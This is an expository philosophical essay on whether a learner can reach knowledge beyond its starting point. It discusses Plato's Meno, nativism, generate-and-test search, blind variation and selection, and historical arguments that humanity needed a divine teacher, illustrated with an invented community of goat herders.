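# Can a Learner Go Beyond Its Starting Knowledge? The Impossibility Argument and the Evidence of Human History

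## What does the argument claim, and what would refute it?

Philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years whether a learner who knows only elementary things can reach advanced knowledge unaided. The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge, and is closely related to the dispute over nativism, the view that some knowledge or concepts are inborn. Plato leaned strongly towards nativism and Aristotle opposed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* follows that dispute through the rationalists and empiricists of the seventeenth century to its revival in the second half of the twentieth, when psychologists returned to studying the mind. Plato's dialogue *Meno* already contains a similar puzzle, about how anyone can search for what they do not know. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently made similar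 arguments about machines.

Pessimists argue that a learner cannot go beyond its starting knowledge unless something outside it supplies the rest. The usual counterexample is human history. People once knew no mathematics, metallurgy or medicine, and nobody who knew more taught them, yet some people now know a great deal. The strength of this counterexample depends on exactly what the pessimists rule out.

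*Starting knowledge* is what a learner knows, can do and can express before the learning in question begins, including anything inborn. *External input* is anything that reaches the learner from outside, either instruction from someone who knows more or observation and feedback from the world.

As a running example, consider an invented community of herders who can count but have no arithmetic. They can use their list of number words to find that a pen holds seven goats, but to find the total of seven goats and five goats, they have to put the animals together and count again. Could they arrive at arithmetic by themselves? The example starts with counting already in place because how people get from inborn abilities to mathematics is a separate controversy. *The Innateness Hypothesis and Mathematical Concepts* (De Cruz and De Smedt, 2010) describes the connection between infants' elementary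 number skills and formal mathematics as still unclear.

### The premises

1. Whatever a learner ends up knowing came either from its starting knowledge or from outside.
2. Whatever came from its starting knowledge was already there.
3. So a learner without external input learns nothing new.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning from line to line. Premise 1 is hard to deny, though *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) describes an exception, in which a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine. The older man knows how only because he remembers being told, so the information has no origin. Lewis thought this strange but possible. Nobody supposes that the herders could get arithmetic that way, so the premise can stand. The problem is that "already there" and "outside" may not keep the same meaning throughout the argument.

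The first ambiguous phrase is "already there." In one sense, the herders already have the fact that seven and five make twelve, since any of them could find it by counting. Lewis describes something like this when he says that a person who would know a thing if he thought about it knows it implicitly. In another sense, they lack it, because no herder believes it or could use it to plan a trade. If "already there" means that the learner possesses the knowledge, premise 2 is false of the herders. If it means only that the learner could produce the knowledge, premise 2 is close to a truism, but the conclusion then rules out only knowledge that the learner could not have produced, so the herders could still work out arithmetic.

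Two psychologists at Berkeley have tried to put numbers on this difference. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, ask the reader to compare several word processors, each with a full keyboard and so each able to display any text. On a plain one, a typist who wants *The Hobbit* on the screen must supply about 587,000 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. A second program has a button that fills the screen with the whole book, so the text must sit somewhere in its code. A third has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user has to supply only the order. There are 19! possible orders, and log₂ 19! comes to about 57 bits. All of these programs can express the book, but they possess it to very different degrees. For a concept *c*, Rule and Piantadosi define

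degree of possession of *c* = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*),

where *T*(*c*) is the total information needed to specify *c* and *R*(*c*) is the part that the learner must still take from its environment in order to select it.

This turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, which seems right. But it counts information and leaves out effort, so it doesn't settle how to classify a sum that follows from what the herders know but that nobody has worked out.

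An inborn ability to learn raises the same difficulty. Piattelli Palmarini recounts that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget opened a 1975 debate with the linguist Noam Chomsky by claiming that only the functioning of intelligence is hereditary, and that this functioning then creates structures. Such an ability is part of starting knowledge as defined above, but being able to build arithmetic is different from already knowing some. A defender of premise 2 who treats the two as the same assumes what they need to prove.

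What counts as "outside" depends on where we draw the learner's boundary. When a herder teaches her son to count, the lesson comes from outside the boy but from inside the community. Rule and Piantadosi draw the boundary narrowly. They count any source beyond the mechanism that selects concepts as "environment", so even a learner's own memory can qualify.

The problem is easy to see in self-play, where a program learns from games or tasks that it sets itself, scored by fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way from the rules alone and beat an earlier version, AlphaGo, in all of a hundred games. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) treats the rules, and with them the test of success, as coming from outside the loop. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, defines a closed system as one with no inputs and no outputs, and gives an example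 that contains a proof checker. So a fixed test lies outside the learner's loop on one account and inside a closed system on the other. Both choices are defensible, but nobody can say what a learner achieves "without outside help" without first choosing between them. The phrase "from nothing" is also used loosely in this literature. Bringsjord and colleagues introduce "learning *ex nihilo*", learning from nothing, for an agent that reasons from percepts and prior knowledge.

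### Three levels of external input

It helps to fix the boundary around the whole community of herders and ask how much crosses it.

| Level of external input | What reaches the learner | In the counting community |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Lessons from someone who knows more | A visiting trader explains addition |
| Observation and feedback | Events in the world, including the results of the learner's own actions | A herder predicts a total, counts the goats and finds that she was wrong |
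| None | Nothing | The herders sit in the dark with their number words and think |

People tend to overlook the middle row because "nobody taught them" is easily mistaken for "they had nothing to go on". A herder who promises twelve goats and arrives with eleven finds out that her count was wrong, even though nobody taught her.

### Three versions of the claim

The *teaching version* holds that advanced knowledge must come from someone who already has it. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop of Dublin, used this reasoning to argue that the first civilised people must have had a teacher. In the running example, the herders must wait for the trader, however many goats they count. People make the same claim about language models, programs that learn to predict human text, when they say a model can only repeat what its human sources already knew.

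The *closed-system version* holds that a learner cut off from all instruction and observation can gain no knowledge. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues instead that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it gets informative feedback that matches the intended goal, keeps a broad enough range of experience and has enough computing resources. The feedback has to come from inside the system, through stand-ins such as a reward function or a critic. He asks the reader to imagine what wisdom a circle of philosophers would have produced after talking undisturbed for millennia, but this thought experiment is not evidence. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is more doubtful about closed loops, but defines them differently. It calls a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence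 all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. The loop's agreement with itself can then replace correction. Self-play with fixed rules is not closed in this sense, and Schaul's proof checker example presumably isn't either. Much of the apparent disagreement is about whether a reliable test built in at the start counts as input.

The *expressive-power version* claims that a learner can never acquire a concept it could not already express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended it by arguing that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about it, which requires a way to state the hypothesis. Unlike in the other two versions, more input doesn't help. If the herders have no means of expressing addition, they can't learn it from the trader's lesson or from counting goats. The numbered argument above allowed that something new could come in from outside.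 The expressive-power version denies this for concepts, so it needs its own defence. The psychologist Susan Carey, one of its main opponents, maintains that children, as they develop, build systems of representation more powerful than the ones they started with (Carey 2014).

### The historical reply

The reply from history is itself an argument, and it too has premises that someone could reject:

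1. At one time nobody had advanced knowledge.
2. Nobody who had it taught them.
3. Some people have it now.
4. So the passage from elementary to advanced knowledge without such a teacher is possible.

The step to the conclusion relies on a very safe principle, that whatever has happened can happen. A claim of impossibility covers every case that meets its conditions, so one real case refutes it, even if no one can explain how that case came about. Many failures elsewhere would not restore the claim. If a thousand communities counted for centuries without inventing addition and one community invented it, the failures would show that moving from counting to addition is hard or rare, but not that it is impossible.

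Lewis proposes that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts those are. Given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape cannot. But if we also include the fact that he never had any training, Lewis cannot speak Finnish either. Both statements about Lewis are true because each holds a different set of facts fixed. "The herders cannot reach arithmetic" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which facts are held fixed. It may mean that they cannot do so given that they have no teacher, or given that they have neither a teacher nor anything to observe.

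Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that Lewis's account fails if "compatible" means logically compatible, since there is no contradiction in a man speaking Finnish without having learned it. The objection looks sound to the extent that ordinary talk of ability involves more than logic. But it doesn't weaken the historical reply, because an event that took place was compatible with its actual circumstances by every standard, including logic, the laws of nature and human psychology.

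A case therefore refutes a version of the claim only if it meets that version's conditions. When AlphaGo beat the best human players, critics could answer that it had trained on a large library of human games, which served as a kind of teacher. That answer didn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses AlphaGo Zero to argue against the idea that machines cannot surpass their human sources, but concedes that Go is much simpler than the real world. AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that no program can surpass human skill without human examples, but it doesn't show whether a program could do so in physics.

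Human history has the same sort of limit. Early people could observe the world at every step, so their case does not meet the conditions of the closed-system version, but it does meet those of the teaching version if nobody taught them. The historical record is also only indirect evidence about expressive power, because it contains what people did express, not everything they could have expressed. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) points out that the concept of number once covered only the positive integers and later came to include zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers. A follower of Fodor can answer that people could have expressed zero all along and merely hadn't.

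One can easily defend the argument against any counterexample by saying that the new knowledge must have been "already there" in the learner, since the learner produced it. Rule and Piantadosi quote Carey's judgment that this use of words makes possession "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody ever denied that the people who invented arithmetic had the potential to invent it. If the argument is defended this way, it no longer gives the herders any reason to expect failure.

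### Bootstrapping

According to the historical reply, humanity has advanced by *bootstrapping*, which means reaching better knowledge, concepts or instruments than one began with, using only the original ones and whatever feedback is available. Carey applies the term to learning that ends in some way qualitatively beyond where it started. She admits that the metaphor may seem puzzling, since people can't lift themselves by their own bootstraps. She keeps it partly because it has a history, and partly because it names the kind of learning that many have argued is impossible.

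A man can't lift himself by his bootstraps because pulling up on his boots pushes him down just as hard. He needs something else to push against. A learner with no external input may or may not be in the same position, but a learner with feedback has the world to push against, and the definition allows for feedback. Booting a computer, which is named after the same phrase, is also a poor model, because a small program loads a larger one that somebody has already written and stored.

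If the herders made any progress, it would look more like this. One of them notices that a pen of seven goats and a pen of five have come to twelve every time anyone has counted them together, so she starts to say "twelve" without counting. Sometimes she misremembers a total and a recount corrects her. After a while she has a stock of sums that she trusts, built using only number words, memory and the goats. She can use these sums to settle a trade between two villages whose goats have never stood in the same field.

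Seymour Papert, a mathematician and early researcher in artificial intelligence, made a related complaint in a text that The Daily Papert reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*. He wrote that Chomsky tended to see certain grammatical structures as unlearnable because he assumed too simple a model of learning. This complaint puts the burden on anyone who tells the herders they cannot get from counting to sums to say which step is impossible, though it doesn't prove that the grammatical structures are learnable.

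## How can anyone find what they do not already know?

Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that learning cannot begin, because nobody can search for what they do not know. Meno, a young aristocrat visiting Athens, has asked Socrates whether people can learn virtue from a teacher. Socrates answers that he doesn't know what virtue is, and he finds fault with each of Meno's definitions. When he suggests that they look for the definition together, Meno objects. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, reprinted in the online textbook chapter *Unit 3*, Meno asks three questions (80d in the standard numbering of Plato's pages). How can Socrates look for something when he has no idea what it is? Which of the things he doesn't know will he look for? And if he comes across it, how will he know that it is what he was looking for?

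Socrates restates the puzzle as a dilemma (80e):

1. Either you know the thing you are inquiring about or you don't.
2. If you know it, you have no need to inquire.
3. If you don't know it, you can't inquire, because you don't know what to inquire about.
4. So inquiry is either pointless or impossible.

This version leaves out Meno's third question, which is probably the hardest of the three. Someone could find the right definition of virtue by luck and not recognize it.

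Socrates replies that the soul is immortal, has lived many times and has already learned everything. He says that what people call learning is recollection, and that recollecting one thing can lead to recollecting the rest. Meno asks for proof, so Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never studied geometry.

### The lesson on doubling the square

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks for the side of a square with twice that area. The boy answers confidently that the side must be twice as long. But a square with four-foot sides has an area of sixteen square feet, and he needs eight. The side must therefore be between two and four feet, so the boy tries three, but that gives nine square feet, which is still too much. When Socrates asks again, the boy admits that he does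 not know. Socrates tells Meno that this is progress, since the boy would never have searched for an answer that he thought he had.

Socrates now starts a new drawing. He puts four copies of the original square together to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square into two halves, each with an area of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

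| Proposed side | Who proposed it | Area in square feet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four feet | The boy | 16 | Too large |
| Three feet | The boy | 9 | Too large |
| The diagonal of the first square | Socrates | 8 | Correct |

The boy would never have reached the answer by naming lengths, because the diagonal is √8 feet long, about 2.83, and no fraction exactly equals √8. If he had kept splitting the difference, he would have tried 2½ feet (an area of 6.25 square feet), 2¾ (about 7.56) and 2⅞ (about 8.27), getting as close as he liked to 8 but never reaching it. Socrates gives him another way to answer by telling him that he can point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

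### Did Socrates give the answer away?

The boy came up with the wrong answers himself, but the right one came from Socrates, even though Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and Meno agrees that all the answers were the boy's own. Socrates drew the diagonals and asked whether they didn't cut the squares in half. When he asked how large the tilted square was, the boy said he didn't understand, and Socrates helped him with another question that needed only a yes. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the boy may have been able to express the answer, but Socrates supplied the information that selected the diagonal from all the other lines.

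So the lesson is poor evidence against the teaching version, since someone who knew more was standing next to the boy. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that the boy could check an answer he had failed to find. Socrates prompted the multiplications, but he didn't have to tell the boy that sixteen is not eight. Once the diagonal was drawn, the boy could count the halves instead of taking the answer on trust. A sceptic might say that a slave will agree to anything, which is a fair worry about the boy's many "yes" answers but less of a worry about the sums.

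The argument for recollection is weaker than the demonstration. Socrates reasons that the boy now has true opinions about geometry, that nobody taught him geometry in this life, and that he must therefore have acquired these opinions before birth or always had them. But the boy could have formed them during the conversation, from Socrates' hints and what he already knew about squares, halves and multiplication. Earlier lives wouldn't help much anyway, because if the soul learned geometry in one of them, Meno can ask how it learned something it did not know. Socrates later says that the soul must always have had the knowledge, which avoids the regress but means that nobody has ever learned anything. Modern nativists also hold that some knowledge is innate, but they drop the earlier lives. Socrates admits that he isn't confident of everything he has said, but he is prepared to fight for the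 claim that people do better if they believe they ought to inquire.

### Aristotle's reply

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle grants that all teaching by argument starts from something the student already knows, but he thinks the dilemma arises only if we treat knowledge as all or nothing. Suppose a student knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, and then comes across a particular triangle drawn inside a semicircle. In one sense he already knew that its angles add up to two right angles, because he knew this of all triangles, but in another sense he did not, because he had no idea that this triangle existed. As soon as he recognises the figure as a triangle, he uses what he already knew to learn something new about it.

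Aristotle also considers a rival solution. Suppose a man claims to know that every pair is even, and a questioner then produces a pair he had never heard of. Did he already know that this pair was even? Some people answered that he knew only that everything *he knows to be a pair* is even. Aristotle replies that nobody proves anything so restricted. A proof about pairs covers every pair, including those nobody has encountered.

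In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle uses the same distinction to argue against recollection. The student never knows the particular triangle beforehand. He comes to know it as he is led to it, and this feels like recognition, which may be why Plato took it for memory. In the same way, a herder who has learned that seven and five make twelve has general knowledge that she can apply to any two pens holding seven and five animals, even in a valley she has never visited.

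This seems right, but it only explains how someone who has a general rule can learn about a new case. The boy had no general rule about doubling squares, and the first herder to work out a sum had no arithmetic to apply. They needed a way to search for something that didn't follow from a rule they already knew.

### Having a test without having the solution

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that Plato's puzzle was still unsolved in the twentieth century. According to *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno* (Simpson, 2026), he argued that if people could state all their knowledge clearly, they could neither know a problem nor look for its solution. Yet scientists do both all the time, so he concluded that they must have tacit knowledge, which they rely on but can't put into words. This includes a sense of what a solution will be like before they find it.

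Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the puzzle can be resolved without tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, agreed in *Discussion* (1976). He traced the mistake to the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. He thought Bradie had a good counterexample but hadn't explained why the premise fails in general. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Simon's explanation was that a problem is well posed once there is a *test* for recognising a solution and a *generator* for producing candidates. Someone can have both and still not have the solution.

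"Knowing what you are looking for" can mean having the answer or having a way to tell whether something is the answer. Premise 2 of the dilemma is plausible only in the first sense, and premise 3 only in the second. The boy knew that he wanted the side of a square with an area of eight square feet, so he had a way to tell whether a line was the answer, even though he did not yet have the answer.

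Arithmetic has a neat example. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school contest in which he had five minutes to find the factors of 8051 without a calculator. The tedious way is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. He needed to go no higher than about 90, the square root of 8051, since if a number has two factors they can't both be larger than its square root. Someone who tries only prime numbers fails twenty-two times before reaching 83, which works. Checking the result takes one multiplication:

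83 × 97 = 8051.

Anyone who can multiply can therefore recognise the factors of 8051 without already knowing them. There is also a shortcut for finding them, since 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Pomerance suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and began the divisions too late to solve the problem.

The *generation–verification gap* is the difference between how hard it is to produce a right answer and how hard it is to recognise one. For factoring, the gap widens as the numbers grow. In the 1970s a magazine column estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Mathematicians factored it in 1994, using a method of Pomerance's that finds factors far faster than trial division. Methods for finding factors had improved greatly since the column, but mathematicians could still check the answer by multiplying.

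*A General Theory of Information and Computation* (2016) connects Meno's third question with this gap through the subset sum problem, which is to determine whether any selection from a set of numbers adds up to a given total. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up, but finding one may require going through almost all the possible selections, and a set of thirty numbers has more than a billion. The P versus NP problem in computer science is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question would make no sense if being able to recognise an answer were the same as already having it, which is the assumption behind Meno's puzzle.

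An answer can also be easy to produce but hard to check. Anyone can predict the price of goats in a hundred years, but no one can check the prediction yet. Meno's original question about virtue is somewhere in between. When he suggests that virtue is the capacity to govern people, Socrates objects that this can't be the virtue of a slave. They can use counterexamples to rule out a definition without having a better one, but they have no procedure for confirming the right one, and the dialogue ends without a satisfactory definition. Simon's reply also doesn't explain how scientists pick out a promising problem, which was a large part of what interested Polanyi.

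In some cases a learner can find the answer without being able to recognize that it has. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) reads the paradox as a problem about learning in the limit, a branch of mathematics that studies learners who revise their guesses as examples come in. Suppose a learner knows that a hidden rule has the form "all the multiples of some whole number", and always guesses the largest number that divides every example so far. It guesses multiples of 12 after seeing 12, multiples of 6 after 18, and multiples of 3 after 15. If 3 is correct, the guess never changes again, but the learner can't tell that it has finished, because for all it knows the next example might be 10. Even its early guesses were good enough for producing correct examples, since every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 3. *Flood and Harvest* concedes that the paradox holds unless the learner has some prior acquaintance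 with what it is looking for. Here the learner knows only the form of the rule in advance, which is much less than knowing the rule.

### Variation and selection

A learner can accumulate results by keeping the candidates that pass a test and using them to generate the next round. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that all growth of knowledge works this way, and called the process "blind variation and selective retention". *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) traces the idea to an 1855 book by the philosopher Alexander Bain, published four years before Darwin described a similar process in *On the Origin of Species*.

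One cycle begins when a herder wants to know the total of seven goats and five goats without bringing the pens together. She knows she can start from seven and say more number words, but she isn't sure how.

1. She tries two methods. In the first, she raises a finger for each word and says "seven, eight, nine, ten, eleven", which uses up five fingers and gives eleven. In the second, she raises the first finger at "eight" and gets to twelve.
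2. She brings the goats together and counts them. There are twelve.
3. She drops the first method and remembers the second.

On another day she has three goats in one pen and nine in the other. She already has a method that works, so she can vary it. She might start from three and count nine more, or start from nine and count three more. Both give twelve, but the second is quicker, so she keeps it.

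The herder needed three things at the start: a source of variants, a test and a memory. Without variants, she would keep repeating her first method and being wrong. Without a test, she would have two methods and no reason to prefer either. Without a memory, she would have to start again every morning. None of the three contains the finished method. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* adds that the process must run more easily in one direction than in the other, a condition that Campbell's phrase leaves implicit. An unstable arrangement can settle into a stable one, but the stable one tends to stay as it is. If the herder were as likely to return to the bad method as to keep the good one, she would make no lasting progress.

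A memory is especially useful when a wrong guess gives a hint about the right answer. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can tell only whether it has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he can set the dials one at a time and needs at most forty trials. The slave boy's test was more like the clicking lock, because it showed that his answers were too large. Trial division is more like the silent lock, because finding that 79 doesn't divide 8051 gives no hint that 83 does.

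Psychologists still disagree about whether human thought works this way. Critics most often object to the word "blind", because people solving problems seldom try things at random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames both sides for failing to define their terms. He describes each idea by how likely the thinker is to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knows in advance about its usefulness. These distinctions separate blindness from randomness. Dividing 8051 by each prime in turn to find a factor is orderly, but a person who does it has no more reason to expect success from 83 than from 79. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² knows before dividing that 90 − 7, or 83, is a factor, so their choice of 83 isn't blind.

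*The Principle of Blind Variation* offers an explanation of where that person got the trick. It says that the expectations that guide a search are themselves results of earlier trial and error that the searcher remembers. The page presents this as a postulate, and it should stay one, because nobody has traced every insight back to blind trials and it is hard to see how anyone could. It is plausible for the herder's second day, when she only varied a method she had already tested. But the case against the impossibility claim doesn't require the postulate to be true of every insight. If variation and selection can work at all, that is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim, whether or not people have other ways of coming up with good candidates.

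The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar view of science, which he called conjecture and refutation. Scientists propose bold theories and then try to show that they are false. No number of successful predictions proves a universal theory, but one clear failure refutes it, so the theories that survive are still conjectures. A passed test therefore establishes less in Popper's version than in Simon's. Multiplying the proposed factors of 8051 settles whether they are right, but no number of correct counts can prove that seven goats and five goats always make twelve, if that is taken as a claim about goats. Refutation is also less clear-cut in practice. If the herder counts eleven goats, her rule may be wrong, but she may also have miscounted, or a goat may have escaped. She has to decide which explanation to accept, and she'd be unwise to give up the rule after one unexpected count.

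### Where does the test come from?

A defender of the impossibility argument can reply that the learner found the answer by using a test, so the knowledge must have been in the test, and that we still have to explain where the test came from.

The first half of this is a mistake, because someone can have a test for an answer without having the answer. Anyone who can multiply can check proposed factors of 8051 or of the 129-digit number, yet nobody factored the 129-digit number until 1994. Similarly, the herder could count a whole herd long before she had a method for adding the numbers in two pens.

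The second half is more serious. If the learner found the test by trial and error, she needed an earlier test to select it, and so on backwards. Aristotle discusses a similar regress for proofs. Every proof needs premises, and if all premises needed proofs, the chain would either go on forever or form a circle. He answers that the chain ends in premises people know without proof. A chain of tests has to end somewhere too, but it doesn't have to end in knowledge. A person who eats a poisonous berry falls ill whether or not she has any idea of poison. Hunger, pain and the collapse of a badly built roof also separate good attempts from bad ones, and nobody had to understand them first. Some of these tests depend on inborn capacities, such as feeling pain, which natural selection can explain without a teacher. This answer works for learners who have a world to act in, but a learner with no external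 input would need its tests built in from the start.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* accepts that a test and a generator are enough to find solutions, but makes two further objections. (Two of its four authors work for the company that sells the memory system it promotes, though neither objection depends on the product.) The first concerns Simon's expectation that the search would follow rules of thumb that people could state. In AlphaProof, a program that proposes mathematical proofs for a proof checker to verify, the sense of which steps look promising is spread through learned numerical weights, and nobody can state it. The checker examines only the finished proof, so something like Polanyi's tacit knowledge survives in the generator. Simon may therefore be wrong about what guides the best searches, even though he is right that searching is possible.

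The other objection is that a loop with an exact test can improve only at what the test measures. The herder who checks her methods against a count will get better at totals, but nothing in that check would lead her to ask whether the goats are healthy. This looks correct for a learner with one fixed test, but people have many tests and can use one to criticise another.

The history of a related problem shows both how a test can halt a search and what happens when people relax it. After doubling the square, one might try to double the cube, that is, to find the side *x* of a cube with twice the volume of a cube of side *a*. The Greek mathematician Hippocrates looked for two lengths *x* and *y* such that

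*a* : *x* = *x* : *y* = *y* : 2*a*.

These proportions give *x*² = *ay* and *y*² = 2*ax*. Squaring the first and substituting the second gives *x*⁴ = 2*a*³*x*, and so *x*³ = 2*a*³, as required. According to *The geometry in Plato's Meno* (2021), Hippocrates couldn't construct these lengths in the plane. Plato's friend Archytas found a construction in three dimensions, but Plato rejected it because it was not planar. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that no planar construction exists, so anyone who kept to Plato's standard could not have succeeded. Menaechmus solved the problem without keeping to that standard, and his solution led to the discovery of the ellipse, the parabola and the hyperbola. Plato's standard raised a real mathematical question, but it was a bad test for someone who wanted to double a cube.

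A test that everything passes also stops progress. If the herder checks only that her total is more than seven, both of her methods pass, and she has no basis for choosing between them.

Unreliable tests do less harm when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a recount gives the right verdict on a method four times out of five. If the herder recounts five times and goes with the majority, she will be right about 94% of the time, though this takes more work. But if the same goat is behind the same rock at every recount, she gets the same wrong verdict each time, and repetition doesn't help.

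The worst case is a test that consistently favours the wrong answer. Suppose a man in another village owes the herder seven goats and five goats, and she tests her methods of adding by whether he accepts the total. He accepts eleven and argues when she says twelve. She will drop the method that works and keep the one that leaves her a goat short, and she will grow more confident in it with each debt she collects.

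## Did the first people need a teacher?

Socrates drew the diagonal for the slave boy, and theologians and philosophers have long disputed whether humanity as a whole needed similar help. The historical reply assumes it didn't. Defenders of the teaching version agree that people once knew very little and now know a great deal, but infer that somebody must have taught them.

### Revelation or reason

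Around 920, two men from the Persian city of Rayy, both named al-Razi after it, debated where knowledge comes from. Abu Bakr al-Razi was a physician and philosopher, later known in Europe as Rhazes, whose medical books were taught in European universities. Abu Hatim al-Razi was a missionary for the Ismailis, a branch of Islam whose members believe that the faithful need a religious leader, the imam, to guide them to the truth.

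As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abu Bakr al-Razi* reconstructs the debate, Abu Bakr argued that God gives everyone reason so that they can work out for themselves what to pursue. If God gave only a few people the knowledge that everyone needs, he argued, that would be unjust, and the followers of different leaders would end up fighting each other. Abu Hatim argued that God must have revealed even the sciences, which people then handed down, because investigators in different parts of the world could not have coordinated their work or shared what they had learned.

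Abu Hatim wrote the record of this debate himself, to refute his opponent, and scholars disagree about how far to trust it. In one of his surviving works, Abu Bakr writes respectfully of "books sent by God", and a later theologian quotes him interpreting the Qur'an to agree with his philosophy. Abu Bakr may have been attacking only the Ismaili belief in an imam, not prophecy in general.

Even if the record is accurate, Abu Bakr's argument depends on what a just God would do, and it doesn't explain how anyone discovered a medicine. It also requires God to supply reason. Both men thought God had provided people's starting knowledge, but they disagreed about whether he had also provided the sciences.

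Abu Hatim raised a real difficulty, because no physician in Rayy could test every plant that grows in India. But people can share results without a plan, even across centuries. A trader brings a root and a story about what it cures, a physician tries it, and someone writes down what happened. Abu Bakr's own *Comprehensive Book* is a huge collection of excerpts from Greek and Arabic medical writers, with his own observations that supported or contradicted them. He also wrote a book of objections to Galen, the Greek physician he considered the greatest medical authority, who had died about seven centuries earlier.

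### Could people have invented language?

In eighteenth-century Berlin the dispute was about language. Johann Peter Süssmilch, a pastor who is better known today as a founder of demography, presented an argument to the Prussian Academy in 1756 and published it ten years later:

1. Language is so orderly that only beings who could already reason could have invented it.
2. People can't reason without language.
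3. So people could not have invented language, and they must have received it from God.

As evidence of the order, Süssmilch claimed that about twenty letters were enough to write the sounds of every language.

The philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder replied in his *Treatise on the Origin of Language*, which won the Academy's prize and appeared in 1772. He denied the claim about letters because no alphabet captures all the sounds of a living language. His main objection was that a divine teacher would not help. If God had spoken to people without reason, they would have heard only noise. If they had enough reason to understand that a sound stood for a thing, then by premise 2 they already had language. So Süssmilch's premises rule out learning a first language from a teacher as well as inventing one.

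Herder also described how people might have formed their first words. A man sees a sheep and, from its many features, picks out its bleating as the mark by which he will recognise it next time. Herder thought this mark was already a word, even before the man said it to anyone, and that reason and language therefore began together.

The objection succeeds against Süssmilch's argument, but it doesn't show that people could have managed without a teacher. Children learn thousands of words that they would never have come up with, so understanding a lesson seems to take less ability than inventing what it teaches. Herder answered that children are always inventing language along with their parents. That is partly true, since children do invent forms such as "goed", but it doesn't show that learning a language takes as much ability as inventing one.

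A better answer is that reason and language come in degrees. Someone with a few signs can think some thoughts they couldn't have before, and these thoughts may help them make more signs. Similarly, the herders use number words to work out their first sums and then use those sums to work out others.

Something like this happened in Nicaragua. In the late 1970s, schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had no common language. The teachers mostly failed to teach them Spanish, but the children developed a sign language among themselves. Younger children who joined later gave it a more regular grammar. The children had modern human brains and grew up around people who talked, so their case can't show how language first began. But nobody knew this language before they made it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a language must come from someone who already has it.

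### Whately's argument for a divine teacher

The economist Richard Whately gave the fullest version of the argument in *Introductory Lectures on Political Economy*, delivered at Oxford in 1831. He hoped to remove the impression that economics was hostile to religion. He argued that "savages", his word for the peoples who seemed to him to have the fewest arts, had never become civilised in anything like the way economists of the time liked to describe. In their accounts, one man in a tribe of hunters makes better bows than his neighbours, so he gives up hunting and exchanges bows for food. Another plants the fruits he used to gather, and a third keeps wild animals in a pen so that he needn't chase them.

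He argued roughly as follows:

1. No community has ever risen from "utter barbarism" to civilisation without outside help.
2. Some communities are civilised.
3. So the first civilised people had outside help.
4. No other human beings were advanced enough to give it.
5. So the help came from God.

Whately kept the Bible out of his premises because he wanted the conclusion to confirm it independently. He compared his argument with the familiar one that man could not have made himself and so must have had a creator. He also compared "savages" to the soil of Australia, which was well suited to wheat but would never have grown any if nobody had brought the seed.

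Premises 2 and 4 are plausible, so most of the dispute concerns premise 1. Whately's evidence was that voyagers had visited many such peoples at long intervals and found them unchanged. New Zealanders seemed no more advanced when James Cook arrived in 1769 than when Abel Tasman reached the country 127 years earlier. In a lecture of 1854, part of which appears in The International Library of Masterpieces' *Richard Whately* (1901), he added Charles Darwin's remark that the canoes of Tierra del Fuego had stayed the same for 250 years. He also said that nations with traditions about becoming civilised always say that a foreigner or a being from heaven taught them the arts.

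These traditions are weak evidence. People who don't know where farming came from may well make up a founder, and enough retellings could turn a real inventor into a god. Whately admitted that the traditions might mix truth with fable, but he thought their agreement was enough.

Whately didn't think that God had taught people everything. He took the metalworking and musical instruments mentioned in Genesis to be human inventions, though he thought fire was probably a gift, because an untaught person would have run away from it. He also allowed that the ancient Germans could have advanced by their own efforts, since they already had crops, cattle and metal. He explained how a people without writing might invent it, starting with verses that were easy to remember and moving on to pictures, then hieroglyphs, and finally letters. Whately had no objection to this kind of bootstrapping once a community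 had reached a certain level.

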